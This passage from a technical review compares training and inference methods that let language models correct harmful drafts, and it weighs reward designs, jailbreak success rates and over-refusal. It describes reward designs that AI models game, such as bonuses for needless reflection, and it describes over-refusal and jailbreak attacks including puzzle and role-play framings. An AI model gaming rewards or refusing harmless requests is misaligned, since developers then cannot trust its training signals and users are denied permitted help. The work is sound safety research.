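| RECAP | 98.70 | 88.75 | 91.87 |

The reset token made the model safer but much less helpful on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which the original reset-token paper did not test. However, RECAP's training data includes 1,000 benign prompts chosen to reduce over-refusal, so its comparison with the reset token may partly reflect the data. The data cannot fully explain RECAP's result, because ordinary reinforcement learning used the same prompts and still reduced helpfulness to 78%. On a larger model, R1-Qwen-14B, ordinary reinforcement learning and RECAP both scored 96.8%, so the overcautious openings may help only when a model has started to refuse too much.

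Other experiments used bad openings only for harmful prompts. Helpfulness fell as more of the harmful prompts had one. When all of them did, the model was also less safe than at intermediate shares, because it never practised starting its own reasoning safely. Openings of up to 500 words improved safety, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined. Training with safe openings worked less well than training with no openings, since the model could get the reward just by following them.

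### Is the mismatch really the problem?

RECAP's results suggest that a model can learn a good deal from mistakes it did not make, provided it writes the correction itself. This counts against the strongest version of the objection to fixed data. RECAP's openings are fixed, and in the main experiments they came from a different model than the one in training. Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B once with openings from R1-Qwen-7B and once with openings from a small Llama model. It handled 90.7% of WildJailbreak attacks safely with the R1-Qwen-7B openings and 89.9% with the Llama openings, and its XSTest scores were 91.0% and 91.2%, respectively.

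The Self-ReSET experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch either. Its fixed openings for harmful prompts came from R1-Qwen-7B, so they were that model's own mistakes, at least at the start of training. If unfamiliar mistakes were the main problem, fixed openings should have come closest to Self-ReSET on R1-Qwen-7B. Instead, Self-ReSET led by 16.4 percentage points on that model and by only 1.6 on R1-Llama-8B.

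One possible explanation is that the fixed openings became outdated as the model changed. Another is that the two methods cut the reasoning differently. The fixed openings have a set length, while Self-ReSET stops at the first sign of harm, which makes it easier for the model to correct itself. Self-ReSET also starts from a harmful opening whenever one is available, while the fixed method does so in half of the cases. A fairer test would cut the reasoning the same way and use harmful openings equally often in both methods, but refresh the openings in only one. Zhang and colleagues also did not test a DPO model, so their results do not show how well preference pairs would have done.

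### Removing only the harmful text

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* offers better evidence that practice on a model's own mistakes matters. Its method, RLBF, trains a model to name the type of violation and then state how many tokens to remove. Software deletes that many tokens from what the user sees, and the model continues from the last good sentence. The deleted text stays in the model's context, so it can still influence what comes next. RLBF used an average of 73 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE, the earlier editing method that copies out the faulty passage.

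Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 examples made by inserting violations into safe answers. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own answers from plain prompts. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

| Training | Harmful text inserted partway through the answer | Ordinary harmful requests |
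|---|---|---|
| Original models | 68–81 | 24–28 |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 61–72 | 22–25 |
| Supervised stage only | 3–6 | 14–17 |
| Both stages (RLBF) | 3–7 | 1–2 |

The supervised stage was enough to handle inserted harmful text, which closely resembles its training examples. On ordinary requests, where the models wrote the harmful text themselves, it left most of the problem in place, and reinforcement learning then almost eliminated it. We would expect this if the mismatch between the training examples and the models' own text mattered. The reset-token models showed a similar gap after their warm-up.

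Much of the gain came from backtracking itself. When the researchers stopped a trained model from producing the backtracking tokens, the success rate on ordinary requests rose from 1% to 18%. Blocking the tokens only in the middle of answers raised it to 7%.

Following the description of the supervised examples literally would train the model to backtrack after safe text, because the input ends just before the inserted violation and the target begins with the command to backtrack. A developer should put the violation in the input and exclude it from the loss.

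RLBF's reward covers both halves of the desired behaviour:

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Gives a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Removes harmful text and continues well | +1 |
| Removes harmful text but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Removes safe text | −0.5 |
| Gives a harmful answer without backtracking | −1 |

These scores determine how sure the model should be before it backtracks. Let p be the probability that the draft contains a violation, and assume that the rest of the answer goes well either way. Carrying on has an expected score of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Backtracking has an expected score of p − 0.5(1 − p), or 1.5p − 0.5. The two are equal when p is 3/7, so the model should backtrack when a violation is more than about 43% likely. A penalty of −1 for needless backtracking would raise the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of −3 would raise it to 67%. A developer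 can therefore set the threshold directly, which is harder to do by changing the mixture of preference pairs.

The penalty works only if the scorer can recognise a needless revision. The researchers checked their scorer on 100 responses and found it 98% accurate. But they sorted all 100 by how severe the violation was, so the set apparently contained no safe responses and could not be used to measure false alarms. When they trained with a weaker scorer that was 82% accurate on the same set, attacks on ordinary requests still succeeded only 2–4% of the time.

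The main results do not include an over-refusal benchmark or a rate of needless backtracking. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original models', but such tests are weak evidence about over-refusal.

### What on-policy pairs could repair

Developers can address much of the mismatch without reinforcement learning by building pairs from on-policy data, meaning text that the model in training has just written. They could adapt Self-ReSET's procedure as follows:

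1. Let the current model answer harmful prompts, and cut each harmful answer where the harm first becomes recognisable.
2. Have the model continue several times from each cut.
3. Mark a safe continuation as chosen and a harmful one as rejected.
4. Train with DPO for a while, then repeat the process with the updated model.

The model would then have written both the draft and the correction, so it could not tell the two responses apart by their author's style. The responses would also share an opening, which cancels in the DPO loss. Answers to safe prompts could supply counter-pairs in the same way. When the model interrupts a good draft, the developer can cut the answer just before the trigger, block the trigger, and use the uninterrupted continuation as the chosen response.

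The pairs would still go out of date between rounds, though more rounds would reduce this. If the model never recovers from an opening, there is no chosen response for a pair. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because a group in which every answer fails provides no training signal. A warm-up helps with both methods.

Repeated sampling would not fix DPO's other weaknesses, such as a loss that can fall without making the trigger much more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model gets the reward only if it produces a successful correction. None of the experiments above compared refreshed pairs with reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much refreshed pairs would narrow the difference.

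### A bonus for reflecting, whether or not it was needed

A badly designed reward can also teach over-reflection. In *REFLECTOR*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address jailbreaks that lead a model to assemble a harmful request for itself, for example by solving a word puzzle, so the harm appears only after the model has started answering. They first fine-tune a model on 1,500 such attacks and 500 general requests. For the attacks, they cut off the model's answer after a random step and have GPT-5 write a reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model starts from plain prompts.

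A harmless final answer scores 1 and a harmful one 0. There is also a bonus of λ, normally 0.3, if the model reflects and ends harmlessly, and a penalty of the same size if it reflects and ends harmfully. The formula does not check whether the draft was harmful before the reflection:

| Draft | Reflection? | Final answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | Harmless | 1 |
| Safe | Yes | Harmless | 1.3 |
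| Harmful | Yes | Harmless | 1.3 |
| Safe or harmful | No | Harmful | 0 |
| Safe or harmful | Yes | Harmful | −0.3 |

REFLECTOR's published reward therefore encourages over-reflection. Suppose reflecting has no effect, so the answer is harmless with probability q either way. The expected reward is q without reflection and (1 + 2λ)q − λ with it. Reflecting earns a higher expected reward whenever q is above one half, whatever the size of λ. On a request for a bread recipe, q is close to 1, so the model gets almost the full bonus for a pointless reflection. A needless refusal also counts as harmless, so the formula doesn't discourage over-refusal.

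The software may be stricter than the formula, because Ma and colleagues say that their scorer, another language model, also gives feedback on how effective the reflection was. On the other hand, they put all their fine-tuning examples, including the general ones, into a format with explicit reflection markers. This could teach the model to reflect on ordinary requests even before reinforcement learning begins.

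The safety results are strong. On DRA, a puzzle attack, the share of attempts handled safely rose from 10.0% to 92.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.7% to 90.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Both models score 100% on XSTest, but here the score measures how often they refuse harmful prompts. The main results do not measure over-refusal.

Some evidence suggests that the model doesn't reflect at length on everything. Its answers to GSM8K mathematics problems averaged 228 tokens before training, 251 after fine-tuning and 237 after reinforcement learning. But short reflections would add little to these averages, so counting reflections would show much more clearly whether the bonus caused a problem.

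Ma and colleagues also blocked the reflection marker in the trained Llama model. The share of DRA attacks handled safely fell only slightly, from 92.3% to 90.8%. They conclude that the model has internalised the correction and no longer needs the marker. It may instead have learned to correct itself in ordinary words, or many of its reflections may have made no difference to the outcome. Reading the drafts it produces with the marker blocked would help distinguish between these explanations.

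The test of the bonus is hard to interpret. Without the bonus, the model scored lower on every safety test. But three of its five reported scores are identical, to two decimal places, to those of the model that had only supervised fine-tuning, so the table may contain a copying mistake. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.8 lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, from 45.2% to 42.2%.

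### Paying for harmful reasoning

Methods that train a model on its own mistakes only work if the model makes some. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts to four models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. The models' reasoning mostly stayed harmless, but when it became harmful, the final answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that a model that never considers a harmful interpretation cannot rule it out properly, so it refuses ambiguous requests it could have answered.

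Their method, SEAR, rewards the model for harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer. If M is a harm score from 0 to 1 given by a moderation service, z the reasoning and y the answer, the rewards on harmful prompts are:

r_h(z) = min(M(z), 0.3)

r_s(y) = 1 − M(y)

The cap of 0.3 removes any reward for making the reasoning even worse. On harmless prompts, the reward is instead the average of two ratings of the answer's helpfulness.

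A natural first attempt is to add r_h and r_s and apply the total to the whole response. The following invented example shows why this works badly:

| Response | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Response A has the reasoning that SEAR rewards and response B has the better answer, but their total rewards are equal, so the model would learn nothing from comparing the totals. SEAR applies the reasoning reward only to the reasoning and the answer reward only to the answer, so training favours A's reasoning and B's answer.

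When Kim and Kumar used the total reward, the answers soon mostly stopped getting safer, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful. This pattern spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Using separate rewards made training stable. They report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model balances safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size and performs about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method, TARS.

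SEAR is a poor choice where anyone can read the reasoning. In one example, the model works through how to obtain private images and blackmail someone with them before it refuses. Hu and colleagues would count that response as a successful attack. The method also doesn't try to keep drafts safe, since it rewards the model for writing something harmful and then correcting itself. On harmless prompts, the reward discourages harmful or wasteful reasoning only when it makes the answer worse.

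### What a needless revision earns

The methods differ most in how they score a model that interrupts a good draft and then gives an equally good answer. The table shows the scores under each published reward for a harmless request.

| Method | Good answer without revision | Same answer after a needless revision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ReSET | 1 | 1 |
| RECAP | 1 | 1 |
| RLBF | 1 | −0.5 |
| REFLECTOR | 1 | 1.3 |
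| SEAR | Helpfulness score | Same helpfulness score |

Only RLBF directly discourages over-reflection. Self-ReSET, RECAP and SEAR discourage it only when it leads to a refusal or a worse answer. That may be enough when the reasoning is hidden and short, but the model could still learn to question its answers habitually. The RECAP-trained Llama model reflected while responding to 74.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues report that R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning on over-refusal tests became only slightly longer.

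A developer could add RLBF's penalty to the other methods, but would need to reliably label the text before each revision as safe or harmful. Self-ReSET's classifier already provides such labels, but it wrongly flags about 30% of safe reasoning, so the penalty would miss many needless revisions.

### Training cost

Zhang and colleagues report that a typical run on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters takes about 150 hours on H100 processors. RLBF took about 800 hours per model on the older A100, with 550 for reinforcement learning and 250 for the supervised stage. RECAP used 32 A100s for its 8-billion-parameter model and 64 for its 14-billion-parameter model, but total processor time can't be calculated from these counts without running times.

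None of these figures has a matching one for DPO on the same model and hardware, so we can't tell from them how many times more compute reinforcement learning takes. It should take considerably more, mainly because the model has to generate so much text during training. Self-ReSET generates 1,024 responses of up to 8,192 tokens for every batch of 64 prompts, and a classifier has to score them. DPO on fixed pairs generates nothing during training, and the reset-token models needed only a little over a hundred updates. Using on-policy pairs would take an amount of compute between the two, depending on how often the developer rebuilds the pairs and how many continuations the model writes from each cut.

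## Correcting harmful answers without preference training

Preference training needs a better and a worse response to each prompt, and its loss can fall without the model revising harmful answers more often. A developer can avoid both problems by teaching revision through supervised fine-tuning alone, or by leaving the model unchanged and checking its text during or after generation.

### Replacing only the harmful passage

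Sel and colleagues train models to use their editing method, BSAFE, with supervised fine-tuning alone. An edit starts when the model produces its marker for going back, and it adds the length of the faulty passage plus its replacement to the output. A safe answer requires no additional text unless the model edits it by mistake.

Sel and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write the training data, which consists of 128,000 questions with answers that begin well and then include sexist, racist, dangerous or illegal sentences. The same model wrote a safe replacement for each harmful passage. As with RLBF, the printed training formula omits the harmful passage from the input, and a developer should add it.

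To test the method, the researchers inserted the start of a harmful passage partway through 100 answers. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully.

| Training | Harmful continuations (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 52 |
| "Reset" | 45 |
| BSAFE | 9 |

Sel and colleagues credit the method in the "Reset" row to Qi and colleagues, who train a model to switch from harmful text to a refusal, not to the group that trained a reset token with DPO. The row therefore does not test preference pairs. BSAFE also reduced harmful continuations from 61.0% to 5.7% on 300 requests from HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful requests.

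There is little evidence on whether BSAFE leaves safe answers alone. Scores on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, changed by at most half a percentage point, but the training data included problems from both sets, and mathematics problems rarely resemble harmful content. These scores don't measure how often BSAFE edits a harmless sentence about crime or medicine. A mistaken edit should do less damage than a mistaken reset, because the rest of the answer is kept.

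The operator can adjust the score of a safety policy's marker, as with the reset token, to make edits for that policy more or less common. Sel and colleagues propose this control but report no experiment with it.

The markers also help preserve revision during later fine-tuning. Sel and colleagues find every position where the original BSAFE model gives its markers a combined probability above 1%. At those positions, training keeps the markers' probabilities close to their original values, and elsewhere the model learns from the new data as usual. After they fine-tuned the model this way on 100 harmful examples, harmful openings from HEx-PHI succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 80.3% under an earlier method that protects only the first few tokens of an answer. A developer could probably protect a reset token in the same way.

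### Refusing at any position

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, train a model to break off a harmful answer with the word "sorry". They call the method decoupled refusal training, or DeRTa. In the notation used for the other losses, with a harmful response y⁻ of T tokens and a random cut k, the loss is:

L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y⁺ | x + first k tokens of y⁻)] − E[Σ log p_θ("sorry" | x + first t − 1 tokens of y⁻)], with the sum running from t = 1 to T

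The first term trains the model to give the safe answer after a harmful opening, much as the reset-token warm-up does. The second term makes "sorry" more probable at every position in the harmful response. A 200-token response therefore provides 200 positions where stopping is correct, while a preference pair provides one. This could help with the imbalance that may have made the warm-up so weak.

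Yuan and colleagues used 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 general examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, and a Llama model that they had deliberately made harmful wrote the unsafe ones. The table averages their results over six kinds of attack and three tests of helpfulness.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, standard training → DeRTa (%) | Helpfulness, standard training → DeRTa (%) |
|---|---|---|
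| Mistral 8×7B | 77.1 → 12.6 | 70.0 → 70.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70.6 → 8.8 | 81.9 → 81.4 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.9 → 2.2 | 89.3 → 87.0 |

The paper's text gives averages of 79.1% and 8.7% for Mistral, which do not match the individual results it reports, but the improvement is large either way.

DeRTa adds nothing to a reply until the model stops to refuse, and it needs no software to hide text, but the user sees whatever the model wrote before the apology. In one example, a user asks the model to answer as itself and again as a character without rules. As the character, the model agrees to help open a fake bank account, then apologises and refuses in the next sentence. It has given no useful information by then, but if it stopped later, several harmful steps could remain on the screen.

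The method's weak point is its treatment of safe drafts. The second term of the loss starts before the model has written anything and continues through openings that are still harmless. For example, an answer about robbing a bank might begin by recommending a team of professionals, which is also sensible advice for opening a restaurant. The loss has no equivalent of the preference pairs that penalise interrupting a safe draft, so the model has to learn from the general examples when to continue. The helpfulness tests cover mathematics, exam knowledge and general instructions, so they are weak evidence about over-refusal.

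### Thinking about the request first

Revision training does little directly to help a model that refuses harmless questions from the first word. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a model to reflect on a request before answering it. The model reflects when a request seems related to safety, and should answer ordinary requests immediately.

The training set has only 2,000 examples. In 1,800 of them, the model answers a general request directly. In the other 200, it explains what is wrong with a harmful request and then refuses. The researchers fine-tuned 15 models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, once with explanations written by the model itself and once with explanations from GPT-4. A third version of the training set had the same refusals without explanations.

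Llama-2-70B answered 64% of XSTest's safe prompts after training without explanations and 96% after training with GPT-4's explanations. The improvement is surprising because every explanation in the training data leads to a refusal, so no example shows the model reasoning about a suspicious request and then helping. Si and colleagues conclude that reflection makes models depend less on individual alarming words.

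GPT-4's explanations reduced false refusals more than the models' own did, and they seem safer. The main results include safety scores for four models. When these models learned from their own explanations, their compliance with one set of malicious instructions rose by one to three percentage points. When they learned from GPT-4's, compliance fell for two models, rose for one and stayed the same for the other.

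A prompt alone can give part of the benefit. When Si and colleagues told existing chat models to reason about each request before answering, the share of XSTest's safe prompts that Llama-2-7B answered rose from 84% to 94%, and Gemma-7B's rose from 52% to 68%. Both still complied with only about 1% of the unsafe prompts. The prompt is easy to try before training, but it makes the model reason about every request, while the trained model is meant to reason only about suspicious ones.

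In either form, the user waits for the reflection to finish before the answer begins. The method also gives no protection if the model approves a request and its answer turns harmful halfway through. It suits a developer whose main problem is false refusals, and it could precede revision training.

### Checking the text every 32 tokens

Progressive Self-Reflection leaves the model's weights alone and puts the trigger in the software that runs it. Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, describe a loop with three steps:

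1. The model writes 32 tokens.
2. The software adds a sentence asking whether the text so far is harmless or harmful, and compares the model's probabilities for those two words.
3. If "harmless" is at least as probable, the software removes the added sentence and the model continues. Otherwise, the software deletes everything after the last point that passed a check, and the model tries again or gives a prepared safe reply.

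Each check takes little compute because the model reads one short question and writes no explanation. But in the experiments the model always picked the most probable token, so retrying from the same point would normally produce the same text. A developer who copies the method needs to add some randomness at that point, change the prompt or use the prepared reply.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "One check" covers only the first 32 tokens, and "unlimited" means checks continue to the end of the answer.

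| Attack | No checks (%) | One check (%) | Unlimited checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI requests with harmful openings | 77.47 | 11.11 | 5.86 |
| AutoDAN | 72.88 | 4.04 | 0.00 |
| GCG | 73.86 | 33.80 | 15.77 |
| PAIR | 28.57 | 26.53 | 18.37 |
| DeepInception, which uses hypnotic framing | 86.60 | 67.60 | 29.10 |
| Requests disguised as language games | 88.62 | 85.20 | 46.22 |
| CodeChameleon, which hides requests in encrypted code tasks | 96.44 | 92.31 | 60.52 |

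The paper's main result is the fall from 77.47% to 5.86% in the first row, where the harm is obvious from the start. A single check achieves most of that reduction. Many attacks that use disguised requests succeed even with unlimited checks. Phan and colleagues explain that the method can catch only what the model classifies as harmful. More checks don't help if the model misclassifies the text each time.

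### Choosing the number of checks

Checking every answer to the end would slow down harmless replies, so Phan and colleagues add a small neural network that predicts how many checks a request needs. Its input is the language model's internal representation of the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer.

To train the predictor, the researchers run the checks on known harmful and harmless requests and record the first check at which the model flags its own text. If that is the third check, the correct prediction is three. For a benign request, the correct prediction is zero, although the paper's introduction describes one check at the end of the answer. The difference matters because zero checks leave no defense against an attack that the predictor mistakes for a benign request.

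The researchers measured the time taken to summarise harmless conversations. They measured safety on AdvBench requests with ten tokens of a harmful answer already in place. The predictor was trained on neither set.

| Model and schedule | Time on harmless summaries (seconds) | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one check | 4,822 | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, predicted number | 4,000 | 8% |
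| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two checks | About 4,220 | Under 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, predicted number | 2,752 | Under 3% |

The predictor cut the time by about 17% on Llama and 35% on Qwen with no loss of safety. In a further experiment, checking every 16 tokens balanced safety and speed better than checking every 32.

Unlimited checks hardly changed Llama's scores on summaries, mathematics, science questions and general knowledge, where false alarms are unlikely. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the model could misjudge benign text and go back for no reason, but their main results don't include a refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous. Those are the requests on which the predictor is most likely to trigger checks and the model is most likely to judge a safe draft harmful. A developer should run XSTest with the checks switched on before relying on this method.

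### When asking a model to reflect backfired

Progressive Self-Reflection assumes that a model can judge its own text. Earlier experiments show that this assumption can be badly wrong. For *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, researchers collected 445 offensive and 482 harmless French sentences that three models had all translated into English. They used seven different prompts to ask each model to review its own translations.

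The table compares two of the prompts. Both ask whether the translation is safe or unsafe. One offers the answers "unsafe" and "safe", and the other offers a refusal or a repeat of the translation.

| Model | Answers offered | Offensive translations blocked (%) | Harmless translations blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Unsafe or safe | 29.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Refuse or repeat | 81.2 | 1.8 |
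| Gemini-1.5-Flash | Unsafe or safe | 17.3 | 0 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | Refuse or repeat | 12.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unsafe or safe | 29.4 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Refuse or repeat | 95.8 | 96.5 |

With both prompts, Llama blocked a larger share of the harmless translations than of the offensive ones. Every model had translated all of these sentences before the reflection step, so that step caused all the lost translations. In the published prompts, the answer that blocks the translation always comes first, and a small model that tends to pick the first option would block almost everything. Swapping the order would test whether Llama has this tendency.

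GPT-4o-mini did much better. In runs with random sampling, it kept 97.8% of the harmless translations when it reviewed its own draft translations, but only 82.9% when it judged the French sentence without a translation. This supports judging the draft together with the request.

All three are small models from 2024, and "unsafe" here means offensive language, which people can have good reasons to translate. The results are therefore weak evidence about current models or dangerous instructions, but they do show how much the prompt's wording matters. Across the seven prompts, Llama blocked between 6.8% and 97.6% of harmless translations, although the most lenient prompt also blocked only 9.7% of the offensive ones. A developer therefore has to test the exact prompt on safe answers as well as harmful ones. A separate review also adds another model call for every reply, including the harmless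 ones.

### Correction by a second model

If a model judges its own text poorly, another model can review it instead. In the translation experiments, GPT-4o-mini also reviewed the other two models' translations. It blocked 79.5% of the offensive ones but kept only 82.1% of the harmless ones, so using a stronger reviewer did not eliminate overblocking.

*Aligner* (Ji and colleagues, 2024) went further by training a separate model to rewrite harmful answers. The corrector does not depend on which model wrote the answer, so it can serve several models. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) objects that the operator also needs a detector to decide when to call the corrector. Each additional model takes up memory and has to read the conversation from the beginning.

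An outside detector can still be worth using. Phan and colleagues compared their checks, called Progressive Self-Reflection, with NemoGuard, a safety classifier with eight billion parameters, on six sets of harmful requests. NemoGuard was safer on three sets, Progressive Self-Reflection was safer on two, and they tied on one.

Campbell and colleagues, who published their framework in September 2026, keep the idea of a separate corrector but run it on the model that wrote the answer. They use adapters, small sets of extra weights that software can switch on when needed. After the model finishes its answer, one adapter, the router, checks the text for six kinds of harm, such as violence or social bias. If it finds one, the adapter for that kind of harm writes a corrected answer.

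The adapters affect only the text after a special marker, so they can reuse the computation the model has already done on the conversation, which ordinary adapters would have to repeat. In tests with five turns, the delay before the first token stayed constant with these adapters as the conversation grew, but kept rising with ordinary ones.

A safe answer can reach the user unchanged in two ways. If the router labels it harmless, the user gets the original. If the router flags it by mistake, the corrector is still instructed to return an empty correction when there is no harm. The operator's software has to keep the original when the correction is empty, or the user will receive a blank reply.

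It is unclear how well this protection works. The router's F1 score was above 80% on all three test sets, but F1 combines missed and mistaken labels, so it does not measure how many safe answers the router would flag. Other language models judged whether each correction was better than the original, potentially harmful answer, which tests whether harm is removed but not whether safe answers are left alone.

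The corrections were good, but preference training may not have been necessary. On SafeRLHF, one of the test sets, Llama 70B compared the original answers with corrections from Granite 3.3 2B, which had been prompted to write them without preference training. It preferred the corrections in 98.7% of comparisons, averaged over the six harms. The trained correctors also averaged 98.7% when tested individually, and the full system with the router averaged 91.3%. Some of that drop may come from the router choosing the wrong corrector. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the untrained Granite models performed similarly.

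The framework's main advantage over a prompt is that the developer can cover a new kind of harm by training one more adapter and retraining the router, without changing the base model. However, it handles only one kind of harm per answer. It also starts correcting only once the answer is complete, so the operator has to hold back every reply to keep users from seeing harmful drafts.

### When each option suits better than preference pairs

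Direct comparisons between these methods and revision pairs are scarce, so the last column below rests mainly on how each method works.

| Option | Extra work on a safe answer | Suits better than preference pairs when |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE | None, unless the model edits by mistake | Most of a faulty answer is worth keeping, or different policies need different settings |
| DeRTa | None, unless the model apologises by mistake | The developer has full harmful responses to train on, and no software can hide a draft |
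| Think-Before-Refusal | A reflection if the request sounds dangerous | The main problem is harmless requests refused from the first word |
| Progressive Self-Reflection | Anything from no checks to one every 32 tokens | The developer cannot retrain the model but controls generation, and the model recognises the harm in question |
| Prompted self-reflection | A second call to the model | The operator can only send prompts, and the exact prompt has passed a test on safe answers |
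| *Aligner* | A detector's check | Several different models need the same corrections |
| Modular framework | A router's check | The rules change often, and users can wait for a complete answer |
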